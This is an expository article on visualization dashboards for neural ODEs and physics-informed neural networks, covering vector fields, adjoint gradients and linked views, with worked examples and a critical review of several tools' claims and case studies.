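# Visualization dashboards as an aid to understanding neural networks in scientific machine learning

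## What there is to see in a neural network trained on a scientific problem

Scientific machine learning applies machine learning to problems that obey scientific laws, usually in the form of differential equations, which describe how fast a quantity changes. Researchers train neural networks to replace slow simulations, solve equations directly, or find the equation behind a set of measurements. A neural network is a formula, a chain of multiplications, additions and simple curved functions. But it has hundreds to millions of parameters (adjustable numbers called weights and biases), and nobody can read it the way a physicist reads a textbook equation. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning*, trace the unease about such "black boxes" to a gap between predicting and understanding. A scientist can have a model that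 forecasts a system accurately and still be unable to explain why the system behaves as it does.

A visualization dashboard puts several plots of the same network on one screen, typically the curves it predicts, the law of motion it has learned from data, and the quantities that drive its training. What users can learn from a dashboard depends on what it plots, and most of the plotted objects come from two kinds of model.

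### Two models

The neural ODE (for ordinary differential equation) comes from Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*. They began with the residual network, a common design in which each layer adds a correction to what it receives: h_{t+1} = h_t + f(h_t, θ_t). With more and more layers and smaller and smaller corrections, the sum turns into a differential equation,

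dh/dt = f_θ(t, h),

where h is the state of the system at time t, θ stands for the parameters, and f_θ is a neural network. The network supplies only the rate of change. To get a prediction, a numerical solver takes a starting state h(t₀) and accumulates the rates, so that h(t₁) = h(t₀) + ∫ f_θ(t, h) dt. The model therefore has two parts, a network and a solver that calls the network at every step, and it can return a prediction for any time, including times at which nobody took a measurement. In a scientific application the entries of h are usually things one could measure, such as voltages, concentrations or populations. In some of Chen and colleagues' own experiments they are hidden quantities inside an image classifier, with no physical meaning, and a plot of them is correspondingly harder to read.

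A physics-informed neural network (PINN) is used when the researcher already has the equation and wants its solution. The network takes a time and a place as input and returns the solution's value there. In *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017) included the equation in the loss, the number that measures how wrong a network is and that training reduces. One term of their loss is the mean squared error against known initial and boundary values. The other penalises the equation residual. To compute it, a program differentiates the network's output with respect to time and space at points scattered across the domain, substitutes the results into the equation, and squares what is left over. If measurements of the system exist, a data term can be added. For Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow that can develop sharp fronts, Raissi and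 colleagues used 100 initial and boundary values, 10,000 scattered points and a network of 3,021 parameters, and reached a relative error of 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ against the exact solution.

For a very small network, the training loss can be calculated by hand. Tahimi (2026), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, uses a network of 22 parameters to solve y′ + y = 0 with y(0) = 1, whose solution is e^(−t). Before training, the network returns 0.1768 at t = 0.5, with a slope of 0.5513. The residual y′ + y there is 0.5513 + 0.1768 = 0.7281, and its square is 0.5301. At t = 0 the network returns −0.1210 instead of 1, a squared error of 1.2566. Tahimi multiplies this error by 10, because in ordinary use the residual is summed over hundreds of points and tends to outweigh the initial condition. The total loss is 13.0961. Although this loss is calculated without the true solution, training on it brings the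 network within a relative error of 4.29 × 10⁻⁴.

The network in a PINN returns the solution itself, which can be drawn as a curve or a coloured map of values over time and space. The network in a neural ODE returns a rate of change, so it can be drawn as a vector field.

### Arrows and the curves they make

Take a population of prey, N, and a population of predators, P, that follow the Lotka–Volterra equations. The constants are those of Coelho, Pires da Costa and Ferrás (2025), in *XNODE*, a set of plots for inspecting neural ODEs:

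dN/dt = 0.1N − 0.02NP

dP/dt = −0.3P + 0.01NP

Left alone, prey multiply and predators die out. Encounters between them, which the product NP counts, cost prey and feed predators.

The state space is the plane with N on the horizontal axis and P on the vertical axis, and each point in it is one state of the system. At 40 prey and 9 predators, the equations give dN/dt = 4 − 7.2 = −3.2 and dP/dt = −2.7 + 3.6 = 0.9. The arrow at (40, 9) therefore points left and slightly up, because the prey population is falling quickly and the predator population is rising slowly. The vector field is the rule that assigns such an arrow, with a direction and a speed, to every point of the state space.

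The prey population is steady where 0.02P equals 0.1, which is the line P = 5. The predator population is steady where 0.01N equals 0.3, which is the line N = 30. The lines cross at (30, 5), where the arrow has no length. This point is an equilibrium, so a system that starts there stays there. The only other equilibrium is the state with no animals. The two lines divide the plane into four regions, and the arrows in each region lead into the next, so the whole field turns anticlockwise around (30, 5).

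A solution trajectory is the path a system follows through state space from one starting state, and it can be found by following the arrows. The crudest solver, Euler's method, follows the current arrow for a fixed time, then repeats with the arrow at the new point. From (40, 9), one unit of time leads to (36.8, 9.9). The arrow there is (−3.61, 0.67), which leads to about (33.2, 10.6). The next arrow is (−3.70, 0.34), which leads to about (29.5, 10.9). Prey have now dropped below 30, and the arrow, (−3.49, −0.06), points downward for the first time because the predators have passed their peak.

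The exact trajectories of these equations are closed loops, because the quantity 0.01N − 0.3 ln N + 0.02P − 0.1 ln P stays constant along each one. In the hand calculation, this quantity rises from −0.7464 to −0.7449 after a single step, which puts the point on a slightly wider loop. Shorter steps reduce the error, and good solvers adjust the step size to keep the error under a set tolerance. Still, a drawn trajectory depends on both the field and the solver, so a fault in the curve may come from either.

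In a neural ODE, the network f_θ replaces the two right-hand sides. A program can draw its vector field without a solver by evaluating the network at each point of a grid over the state space and plotting each output pair as an arrow. A course notebook that shares its title with Chen and colleagues' paper, *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, does this on a 25 by 25 grid for a system whose solutions spiral inward, and plots the trajectory separately. The training data support the trajectory plot much better than the field plot. Coelho and colleagues, for example, trained their predator–prey network on a single curve of 100 time steps starting at (40, 9). A field plot has arrows all over the plane, most of them where there was no training data.

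A flat plot can show only two variables at a time, so if there are four, whoever draws it has to fix the other two at some value.

### The path of training

Training moves a point through a different space. Its basic step, gradient descent, is

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇_θ L,

where L is the loss, η is a small step size (the learning rate) and ∇_θ L is the parameter gradient: a list with one entry per parameter, each stating how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose a little. A setting of Tahimi's 22 parameters is one point in a space of 22 dimensions. As the updates accumulate, the point moves, and the sequence of values it passes through is the training path.

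Researchers often use the word "trajectory" for the training path as well as for the solution of the differential equation, because gradient descent is Euler's method with −∇_θ L as the vector field and η as the time step. But a solution trajectory for the predator–prey system shows how the numbers of animals change over time, while a training path shows how the weights and biases change over update steps. Each point on the training path fixes the entire vector field, and therefore every solution trajectory that the model can produce.

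"Gradient" is also ambiguous. Chen and colleagues once use it for the output of f, the rate at which the state changes in time, and Tahimi interrupts the derivation to warn readers not to confuse the two derivatives. The slope of 0.5513 above measures how the network's output changes with t and is part of the forward calculation. The parameter gradient measures how the loss changes with the weights and is used to train the network. Neural ODEs add the adjoint, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the system's state at a given time.

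The simplest plot of training shows the loss against the number of updates, but different measures of error can favor different models. The course notebook trains 322 parameters for 1,500 updates on snippets of ten consecutive time points, and every hundred updates it also measures the error over the full curve. After 1,300 updates, the error was 0.00065 on the current snippets and 0.326 on the full curve. After 1,500, the snippet error had risen about sixteenfold to 0.0106, while the full-curve error had fallen to 0.131. This is a single run of a teaching example, and small batches make the errors noisy, but a reader who saw only the snippet errors would have picked the model that fit the full curve worse.

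The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the parameters at once, pictured as a surface. Training is meant to move downhill on it. The Burgers network has 3,021 parameters, so any picture of its landscape is a slice, a plot of L(θ* + αu + βv) over a range of α and β, where θ* is the trained parameters and u and v are two chosen directions. *Evolutionary Optimization of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) uses the two directions in which the surface curves most sharply, found from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The resulting slice of a PINN's landscape looked far more rugged than the usual slice for a network fitted to data. The paper attributes this to the PINN's loss, which adds up terms of different scales that can pull in opposite directions. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (February 2026) reported that the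 physics-informed literature still contained no systematic study of these surfaces.

### What "inner workings" can mean

Coelho and colleagues promise that their plots will give "comprehensive insight into the model's internal mechanisms". Such phrases are common, and they can refer to the function a network has learned, the course of its training, or the mechanism in its units and weights.

The function is the network's mapping from inputs to outputs. For the predator–prey model, the input is a pair (N, P) and the output is a pair of rates. A plot of the vector field is a graph of this function. Each arrow shows what the network returns at that point, but not how the network computes it. For example, one network might compute the prey's rate by multiplying NP by 0.02 and subtracting the result from 0.1N, while another works out 0.1 − 0.02P and multiplies it by N. At (40, 9), the first computes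 4 − 7.2 and the second computes 40 × (−0.08), and both return −3.2. They agree at every other point too, so their arrow plots are identical and can't be used to tell the networks apart.

One could reasonably object to drawing the line here, because a neural ODE is the network together with its solver, and its output is a trajectory. On this view, the vector field is inside the model and explains some of its behaviour, such as why two nearby starting states end up far apart. *Approximating velocity fields with planted point attractors via Neural-ODE for classification purposes* (2026) defends this view under the name "dynamical interpretability" and counts it as a form of mechanistic understanding. The paper also states that the analysis does not necessarily reconstruct what each neuron or parameter contributes. It seems fair to say that the field explains the trajectories but not how the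 network produces the field.

The course of training includes the path the parameters take, the gradients along it, and the shape of the loss around it. Plots of these can show that learning stalled, or that one term of a PINN's loss fell while another did not. But even a complete record of how the parameters got their values would not explain what the trained network computes with them. Describing that computation also leaves unexplained how training produced it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that researchers who study the insides of trained networks have generally described the mechanisms they find, and have done much less to explain how and why those mechanisms form.

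A mechanism is the internal computation by which a network produces its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of attempts to reverse-engineer networks, defines it in terms of the network's activations (the numbers its units emit for a given input), the features those activations represent, and the transformations that turn some into others, which together produce a particular behaviour. Researchers often represent a mechanism as a circuit, a part of the network's full wiring diagram whose nodes are components or features and whose edges show what feeds into what. In the example above, a circuit would distinguish the network that computes NP from the one that computes 0.1 − 0.02P. Such work on scientific networks is recent. *PhysSAE* (2026), for example, looks for physical concepts in the hidden layers of PINNs using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express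 a layer's activations as a few active features at a time. It then alters the PINN's hidden state to test whether those concepts affect the output.

### The network or the system

A sentence such as "the populations spiral in towards (30, 5)" can describe a trained network or the animals it models. An arrow plot is enough to check the claim about the network, at least at the grid points, because the arrows are the network's own outputs. Checking the claim about the animals requires a comparison with measurements or with equations that one already trusts. The two claims are easy to confuse because the axes are labelled with the names of the real quantities in both cases. *MPINeuralODE* (2026) shows a neural ODE that fits its Lotka–Volterra training curves well but spirals from other starting states, where the true system runs in closed loops.

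*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) explains that a network's weights, unlike the parameters of the predator–prey equations, do not represent properties of the phenomenon. In those equations, 0.02 is the rate at which predators take prey, and an ecologist can estimate it, dispute it or compare it across species. With a network, whatever one learns about the system has to come from the behaviour of the model as a whole. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (Saves, Palar and colleagues, 2025) adds that equally accurate models can have entirely different internal logic, so an explanation of one may describe something peculiar to that model. Physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) include the physics in the loss, but *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs* (2026) notes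 that a residual near zero shows only that the numbers satisfy the equation. The hidden layers may still bear little relation to the causal structure of the system.

Physicists who write about interpreting neural networks do not define their terms consistently. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, call a model interpretable if one can understand or approximate how it gets from input to output, and explainable if one can then connect that understanding to knowledge of the domain. They give the density profiles of dark matter halos as an example of an empirical formula that is interpretable but unexplained, because it has a simple shape and no known origin. Rowan and Doostan call a model interpretable only if one can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it fills a recognised empirical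 role in a theory derived from them. They conclude that Kepler's laws of planetary motion, though short, were not interpretable until Newton derived them some seventy years later. "Mechanism" also has two meanings. Rowan and Doostan use it for a physical process, such as diffusion, that gives a term in an equation its meaning, while people who study the internals of networks use it for a computation in units and weights. A neural ODE whose vector field matched the predator–prey equations everywhere would capture the ecological mechanism in full, but its mechanism as a network could still be unknown.

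## How linked displays work, and what their makers claim for them

Any single plot of a network leaves something out. A loss curve shows one number per update, but not when or where the errors occurred. A trajectory shows where a prediction goes wrong, but not what the network would have returned from a neighbouring state. A field plot covers the whole plane, but doesn't mark the few arrows that produced the prediction.

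*Cockpit* (2021), a tool that plots gradients while a network trains, gives a simple example of this from image data. Common plotting software adjusts its colours to the data, so images with pixel values from 0 to 255 look the same on screen as images rescaled to between 0 and 1. Looking at the images therefore would not reveal that someone had forgotten to rescale them. But the network's inputs differ by a factor of 255, and a histogram of its gradients changes markedly.

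Linked views are several plots of one model, connected so that selecting something in one plot highlights or recomputes the matching part of the others. *InteractiveGNNExplainer* (2025), a tool for networks that pass information along the connections of a graph, lists "linked views where user selections propagate" among its design principles. It also lets the user edit the graph and immediately see how the prediction changes.

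Linking matters more when a system has more than two variables. One of Coelho and colleagues' test systems is a chemical reaction with four species, A, B, C and D. They drew a field plot for each of the six pairs of species, holding the other two at their starting values. They acknowledge that nobody can compare these plots with their plots of the trajectory. The equation for B, dB/dt = −0.1AB + 0.05C, shows why. The plot of A against B holds C at 0, which leaves only −0.1AB. That term is never positive, so no arrow points towards more B. On the true trajectory, B falls to about 0.59 around time 16 and then recovers, because C turns back into B. A linked display could avoid the problem by redrawing the plot whenever the user picks a new time, with C and D at their values for that time.

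One can rarely draw all the variables at once. *Neural Langevin Dynamics* (2022), which concerns neural differential equations with random noise, calls an arrow plot of even a three-dimensional field "rather hard to interpret". For models whose field always points downhill on some energy surface, it suggests drawing the surface instead. The predator–prey system has no such surface, because its paths return to their starting points, and a path that always runs downhill can't.

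A harder problem is that an error can appear far from its cause. If the arrow at time 10 is slightly wrong, the curve may look fine until time 30, and a user who clicks on the bad stretch will see a part of the field that is correct. Highlighting alone does not solve this, because tracing the error back takes a calculation.

### From the loss back to the field

In a neural ODE, the program first integrates forward from the starting state to the final time T and computes the loss L. It then computes the adjoint, a(t) = ∂L/∂h(t), which measures how much the loss would change if the state at time t moved a little. At time T the adjoint is just the slope of the loss. To get earlier values, consider a short time ε. The state at t + ε is roughly h + εf, so a nudge to the state at t has grown by a factor of 1 + ε ∂f/∂h when it reaches t + ε. That gives a(t)ᵀ = a(t + ε)ᵀ(1 + ε ∂f/∂h), and as ε shrinks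 this becomes

da/dt = −aᵀ ∂f/∂h,

which the program solves from T back to the start.

The weights come in next. Suppose they changed only between t and t + ε. The network's rate would change by ∂f/∂θ times the change in the weights, the state would shift by ε times that, and the adjoint converts the shift into a change in the loss. Each moment therefore contributes aᵀ ∂f/∂θ per unit of time, and the parameter gradient is the total:

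dL/dθ = ∫ aᵀ (∂f/∂θ) dt.

Training needs only the total, but a linked display can plot the quantity under the integral along the trajectory, for instance as colour, to show how much each moment contributes. This quantity has one entry per weight, so the program must reduce it to something drawable, such as its overall size or its value for one layer. If the early part of a curve pushes a weight up and the later part pushes it down by the same amount, the gradient for that weight totals zero, and a plot of gradients alone would look as if training had finished.

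The last link runs from the weights to the arrows. Gradient descent changes the weights by −η dL/dθ, and a program can evaluate the network on the grid before and after the step and draw the difference. For a small step, the arrow at a state h changes by about −η (∂f/∂θ)(h) · dL/dθ. Substituting the integral for dL/dθ gives a sum over the moments of the trajectory, each weighted by the product of ∂f/∂θ at h and ∂f/∂θ at h(t). This product, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much an adjustment made for one state changes the arrow at another. A display could use it to show which arrows would move if training used only a selected stretch of the trajectory. Many researchers don't use plain gradient descent, however. Coelho and colleagues used Adam, which rescales each weight's step according to past gradients, and for such methods it is safer to compare the arrows before and after the step.

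The model dx/dt = f(x, θ) = θx, with x(0) = 1, has one weight and is small enough to work through by hand. The target is x(1) = 2. With θ = 0.5 the solution is x(t) = e^(0.5t), so x(1) = 1.649 and the loss ½(x(1) − 2)² is 0.0617. The adjoint at time 1 is x(1) − 2 = −0.351, which is negative because raising x(1) would lower the loss. Since ∂f/∂x = θ, the adjoint obeys da/dt = −0.5a. Since ∂f/∂θ = x, each moment contributes a(t)x(t) to the gradient of the loss with respect to θ.

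| Time t | State x | Adjoint a | Contribution a·x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | −0.579 | −0.579 |
| 0.5 | 1.284 | −0.451 | −0.579 |
| 1 | 1.649 | −0.351 | −0.579 |

The state grows at the same rate as the adjoint shrinks, so their product is constant and every moment contributes equally to the gradient. Over the interval of length 1, the gradient is −0.579. Differentiating ½(e^θ − 2)² directly gives the same number.

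A time plot of this model, by contrast, shows a growing error. If the real quantity doubles at a steady rate, the prediction is 0.13 too low at t = 0.5 and 0.35 too low at t = 1. A user who looked for the fault where the gap is widest would look at the end of the curve, but the growth rate is too small by the same factor throughout.

One step of gradient descent with η = 0.1 raises θ to 0.558. The end point rises to 1.747 and the loss falls to 0.0320. In the field, the arrow at x = 1 lengthens from 0.500 to 0.558. The arrow at x = 3 changes most, from 1.500 to 1.674, even though the trajectory had not gone beyond 1.65 and there are no data near x = 3.

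If the model also has an offset, dx/dt = θx + b, with b starting at 0, the contributions to the gradient for b are not equal along the curve. Since ∂f/∂b = 1, they are the adjoint itself, which runs from −0.579 to −0.351. They add up to −0.456, and the first half of the curve supplies 56% of that. A display would draw the curve darker at the start, but this doesn't mean the model's mistake lies there. Both θ = 0.693 with b = 0 and θ = 0.5 with b = 0.271 fit the one measurement exactly, yet at x = 3 they give rates of 2.08 and 1.77. The gradient shows which way training will push the model, but not which of these laws the real system obeys.

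Programs can compute the gradient by solving the adjoint equation or by differentiating backwards through every step the solver took. The project page *Neural ODEs for dynamical systems* mentions both methods. Their results differ a little when the steps are coarse. For example, two Euler steps of length 0.5 take x from 1 to 1.25 and then 1.5625. Differentiating back through them gives −0.273 for each step and −0.547 in total, compared with −0.579 from the adjoint equation. The −0.547 is the exact gradient of the solver's approximate answer. A display should state which gradient it plots, particularly if people will use it to decide whether a fault lies in the network or the solver.

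Real data usually contain many measurements. *Stretched and measured neural predictions of complex network dynamics* (2023) derives the gradient for noisy measurements at irregular times. Its loss has one term per measurement, and each prediction starts from the previous measurement, so the gradient splits into one piece per interval. This suits a linked display, because a user can click on a measurement and see the interval that contributes to its error. If the model instead predicts one long curve from a single starting state, the adjoint jumps at every measurement, and an early moment's contribution to the gradient combines the errors at all later measurements.

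### What the existing tools link

*RNNbow* (Cashman, Patterson and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to plotting these contributions. It is a tool for recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a hidden state at each step, h_i = tanh(W h_{i−1} + U x_i). W and U are weight matrices, and the network uses the same W at every step, much as a neural ODE uses the same f_θ at every moment. Standard training sums the contributions to the gradient of W and discards the individual terms. RNNbow keeps these terms, called itemized gradients, and labels each with the step whose error caused it and the step at which it acts on W.

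They trained a network to write C code from the source of the Linux kernel, in batches of 25 characters. One panel has a bar for the largest gradient in each batch. Hovering over a bar shows the batch's characters, the network's guesses, and a stacked bar under each character. The segments of the stacked bar separate the influence of the error made at that character from the influence of errors up to five characters later. Hovering over a segment highlights all the others that came from the same error and lines them up to show how fast the signal fades as it travels back. This fading is a known weakness of recurrent networks, and it also occurs in neural ODEs wherever neighbouring trajectories converge. With θ = −5 in the example above, the adjoint at the start would be under 1% of its value at the end.

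Early in training, most of the gradient came from errors no more than two characters away. Later it came from a wider range of distances, and Cashman and colleagues took this as a sign that the network was learning longer dependencies, which is a reasonable reading of a single run. In one late batch, the network guessed the letter "a" where the code had an opening bracket, and they concluded that it was learning from real mistakes and not overfitting. One training batch can't establish that, because overfitting means performing worse on new data than on training data.

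The computation needed to keep the parts grows with the square of the batch length, and recording every batch would have produced 2,500 times as much data as the training set held. So Cashman and colleagues recorded every hundredth batch and averaged over the 100 units of the hidden layer, which means their display cannot show what a particular unit does. It also doesn't show the path of the hidden state or the rule that moves the state from step to step.

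PINNs need a different layout because they do not learn a rate of change that could be drawn. For an equation in one space dimension, the state at any moment is a curve, so a state space would need a separate axis for every position. The usual plot is a map of the solution over position x and time t. The residual loss is a sum over points on that map, so the program can show each point's share of the loss or gradient where that point lies.

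Xing, Farea and colleagues (2026), in *A Multiplexing Design Space*, worked out how to combine several such maps in one picture. The researchers they worked with relied on loss curves and similar averages, which did not help them decide what to do next. Side-by-side heatmaps were not much better, because it is hard to find the same spot in two pictures, and laying a half-transparent heatmap over another distorts the colours of both. Xing and colleagues tested combinations of display types and found that contour lines or small symbols over a heatmap stay readable. They judged 12 of the 125 possible three-layer stacks effective, and another 15 effective under certain conditions.

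One of their designs, the zebra map, shows the reference solution as a heatmap with white bands and draws the network's prediction over it as contour lines at the same values. Where the prediction is right, the lines follow the bands. A collaborator saw that the lines and bands diverged in the bottom right corner, looked up the residual there, and found that it was high. She guessed that a heavier weight on the physics term, or another weighting method, might reduce the error, but left testing this for future work. A linked display should work this way, helping the user go from a visible error to its location and then to a possible fix.

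Xing and colleagues, in the same collaboration, make it a rule to fix the colour range by hand, so that a colour stands for the same value at every epoch. If the software instead stretches the colours to fit each map, and the residual ranges over ±0.2 at epoch 20,000 and ±0.1 at epoch 40,000, then a residual of 0.1 at the later epoch has the same colour as 0.2 at the earlier one. The rescaled pixels had the same problem, and so would an arrow plot that rescaled its arrows after every training step.

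Their catalogue has 21 quantities, including the parameter gradients of the separate loss terms, the Hessians and the tangent kernel. It also has vectors, which a program estimates from the solution map, using either differences between neighbouring values or methods for tracking motion in video. The method therefore combines gradients with solutions, but it leaves out vector fields that a network has learned as a rate of change.

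The teaching tools show less and are easier to use. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning Playground* trains a small network in the browser on u_t = au, the equation from the worked example, with the growth rate a unknown. Its panels are labelled network, output, prediction and loss. In its PINN mode, a single loss adds the equation residual to the mismatch with the data. At a = 0.5, the curve e^(0.5t) satisfies the equation exactly but misses the target of 2, so the network can lower the total loss by deviating slightly from the equation. The other mode, bilevel local operator learning, separates the two goals. The network takes a as an extra input, and an inner problem trains it to satisfy the equation at and near the current value of a. An outer problem then adjusts a to fit the data. The inner problem has to cover nearby values because the outer problem depends on how the solution changes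 with a. In the worked example, the outer step would use twice the gradient of −0.579, because the Playground's data loss omits the factor of ½.

This tool was modelled on TensorFlow Playground, by Daniel Smilkov and Shan Carter, which let people watch and adjust small networks in a browser. Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026), in *NeuroViz*, credit Playground with live displays of activations, decision boundaries and loss curves, but fault it for not showing how gradients flow backwards or when weights change. Their competing tool shows both. It draws a small network with a number on every connection, sends green pulses forward and red pulses back, and changes each weight when the red pulse arrives. In standard training the program computes all the gradients before changing the weights together, so the staggered updates are presumably a feature of the animation. The tool also prints each neuron's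 equation with its current weights, which shows more of the mechanism than any of the other displays do. But it handles tables of data, such as measurements of iris flowers, so it has neither trajectories nor a vector field.

*PINNLab* (Parthasarathy and Seshaiyer, 2026) describes a MATLAB dashboard for undergraduates. Students begin with observations from ecology, then recover known parameters from synthetic data, and finally fit two rival models to the Hudson's Bay Company's records of hare and lynx trapping. One model is the Lotka–Volterra equations, and the other is a version in which a predator's intake levels off when prey are plentiful. The dashboard plots the reconstructed populations, the estimated constants of the ecological equations and the parts of the loss as they evolve, so students can compare how well a model fits the data with how well it obeys its own equation. Parthasarathy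 and Seshaiyer do not list gradients or vector fields among the displays, although a vector field would be easy to add because each set of constants determines one.

Small demonstrations of this kind are common. *1D Heat Equation PINN*, a program that its maker shared on a forum for the Bokeh plotting library, trains a network in the browser and draws its solution next to the exact one. By contrast, the plots of Coelho and colleagues show the trajectories and vector field of a neural ODE after training, and do not show gradients.

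None of these tools links gradients, trajectories and a learned vector field, although the pieces exist separately. Itemized gradients for sequences date from 2018, arrow plots are much older, and Xing and colleagues already list the tangent kernel that would join them. A neural ODE with two variables would be the natural place to combine them, because its field fits on a flat screen and its adjoint takes little computation. It is an open question whether researchers would learn more from such a dashboard than from the separate plots.

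### The wording of the claims

The makers' descriptions of what users gain go well beyond what the plots contain. Coelho and colleagues use the phrase "comprehensive understanding" in two senses. When they discuss an electrical circuit, they mean the reader's understanding of the model's "decision-making process". In their abstract, they mean the network's understanding of the data, which low training error does not guarantee. The second point is sound and useful, but it concerns how closely the learned function matches the system, so it does not support the claim that readers come to understand the model. "Decision-making process" is also an odd phrase for a neural ODE, which computes a rate of change.

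*Cockpit* makes the largest claim, that one plot can show "the entire model status and dynamics". The plot is a two-dimensional histogram that counts weights by their value and gradient. It is a rich summary of the course of training, but "entire" is too strong. The plot does not record which connection a weight belongs to, so nobody could rebuild the network from it.

Sharma and Rawassizadeh carefully report "transparency" as something their participants perceived, though a reader of the title and abstract might take it for a property of the network. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for inspecting graph-based models of the Earth system, makes a much more modest claim, to offer "interactive evidence, not verdicts". Its makers used it to examine a poorly connected graph of the ocean and a mispredicted field of rainfall, and left user studies to future work.

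The table sorts the claims by whether the display covers the learned function, the course of training or the mechanism.

| Source | The makers' words | What the display covers | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coelho and colleagues | "comprehensive understanding"; "decision-making process" | The function, as trajectories and vector field | Three case studies by the makers, on systems with known equations |
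| *Cockpit* | "the entire model status and dynamics" | Course of training | Debugging examples |
| Cashman and colleagues | "how the network is learning" | Course of training | One use case, on one network |
| Sharma and Rawassizadeh | "transparency" | Course of training, and part of the mechanism in very small networks | Ratings by 31 graduate students |
| Xing and colleagues | "clearer comparative insight" | The function and the course of training | Design work with two experts, both co-authors, and a 90-minute discussion with six more |
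| Parthasarathy and Seshaiyer | "makes the modeling process visible" | The function and the course of training | Description of a teaching sequence |
| *Physics-Informed Machine Learning Playground* | "more accessible for teaching and learning" | The function and the course of training | None; the makers state it as a goal |
| *GNN-VIEW* | "interactive evidence, not verdicts" | The function, and the graph on which the model runs | Two scenarios by the makers |

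## Case studies by the makers of the tools

Of the makers in the table, Coelho and colleagues offer the most detailed case studies. They trained three neural ODEs on data they generated from known equations, so they could draw every plot for both the network and the true system.

Coelho and colleagues apply XNODE, their suite of plots, after training. A time-series plot shows each variable against time. For a state-space plot, the program solves the learned equation from the starting state and draws the variables against each other, with a separate plot for each pair or triple. A field plot is a grid of arrows over two of the variables. The user looks in these plots for attractors (states that nearby trajectories approach), repellers (states that they leave) and saddle points (states that they approach from some directions and leave in others). Coelho and colleagues also propose using the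 plots to spot bad data, find faults in a model and choose between numerical solvers. Of these uses, their case studies address only finding faults.

### The circuit and the predator–prey system

The first system is an electrical circuit with two resistors and two capacitors. The input charges the first capacitor, and the first charges the second:

dV₁/dt = (V_in − V₁) / 0.1

dV₂/dt = (V₁ − V₂) / 0.4

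Both voltages start at 0 and level off at 1. The training data consisted of 1,000 points over 10 units of time, and the network had two hidden layers, of 50 and 108 units. After 10,000 updates the mean squared error was 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network's plots closely matched the true ones.

Since the loss was already low, the plots only confirmed that the model was good. That result still has some value, because a tool that raised false alarms about good models would be useless. But this is an easy case, because the equations have no products of variables and both voltages come within 1% of their final value by time 2, which makes 800 of the 1,000 training points almost identical. If all the error fell in the first fifth of the curve, the typical error there would be 0.04.

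Coelho and colleagues' description of the plots is also less accurate than the match suggests. They describe "an initial linear relationship" between the two voltages that lasts until V₁ reaches its maximum. Solving the equations gives V₂ = 1 − (4/3)(1 − V₁)^¼ + (1/3)(1 − V₁), which curves upward throughout. V₂ is only 0.05 when V₁ is 0.5, and 0.58 when V₁ is 0.99. Either their description is imprecise or the network's curve had a different shape from the true one.

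The second system is the predator–prey pair with the constants given earlier. The network had one hidden layer of 50 units, and Coelho and colleagues trained it for 20,000 updates on a single curve covering 50 units of time. This time the plots looked wrong because they showed the predators hardly changing and the prey declining, whereas in the true system both populations rise and fall.

Coelho and colleagues report a final error of 5.4 × 10⁻¹, or 0.54, and treat it as a hint that the model needed improvement. That figure is hard to reconcile with the plots. An error of 0.54 would be a good fit, because the model would typically be off by 0.7 animals, while the true prey population ranges from about 18 to 47 and the predators from about 2 to 10. A model that always predicted the average of each population would have an error of roughly 52. An error of 54, or 5.4 × 10¹, would suit the plots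 far better, so the minus sign in the exponent may be a mistake.

To make the three cases easier to compare, the table shows each error as a percentage of the error of a model that always returns the averages. I calculated these averages from the true equations, so the percentages are approximate.

| System | Final mean squared error | Share of the error from always returning the averages | Network's plots against the true ones |
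|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2% | Match |
| Predator–prey | 5.4 × 10⁻¹ as reported | 1% (about 100% if the exponent is positive) | Clearly wrong |
| Chemical reaction | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1% | Time plots similar, others differ |

The failed predator–prey model has a lower reported loss than the successful circuit model. Raw losses from different systems are not comparable because they depend on the units, so ranking the models by loss alone could mislead a reader.

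Whichever exponent is right, the time plot of the predictions against the training data would have been enough to show this failure without the true equations. The field plot added a description of the fault that an ecologist could use. By Coelho and colleagues' reading, the network had predators increasing where prey were scarce, and prey increasing where predators were numerous. An ecologist would reject both patterns even without knowing the Lotka–Volterra equations.

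The plots did not identify the cause. Coelho and colleagues suggest it was the network's design or its training settings. The scale of the data may also be the cause. The first layer uses the tanh function, which is almost flat for inputs beyond about 3, so populations of 18 to 47 may all have produced nearly the same output. Dividing the populations by 50 before training would test this, but Coelho and colleagues report no such experiment.

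### The chemical reaction

Only in the third case did the plots show something that the loss had not. The system is the reaction with four species:

dA/dt = −0.1AB

dB/dt = −0.1AB + 0.05C

dC/dt = 0.1AB − 0.05C

dD/dt = 0.1AB

The system starts with one unit each of A and B and none of C or D. The network had three hidden layers of 50, 64 and 50 units, and trained for 10,000 updates on 100 points spanning 100 units of time. The final error was 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, and the time plots of the network and the true system looked alike. The state-space plots differed, especially the plot of B against C, and the field plots showed what Coelho and colleagues call "a pronounced disparity".

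This case is their evidence that a low training error can hide a poor model, but the field plots support that conclusion less strongly than they seem to. In the equations, every unit of A lost becomes a unit of D, so A + D stays at 1 throughout. B + C likewise stays at 1. Each field plot holds the two species it doesn't show at their starting values, so five of the six hold A at 1 or D at 0. The training trajectory meets that condition only at time 0, because A starts to fall immediately. The sixth plot, of A against D, holds B at 1 and C at 0. The trajectory starts at those values and approaches them again as A runs out, although C is still at about 0.02 when the data end.

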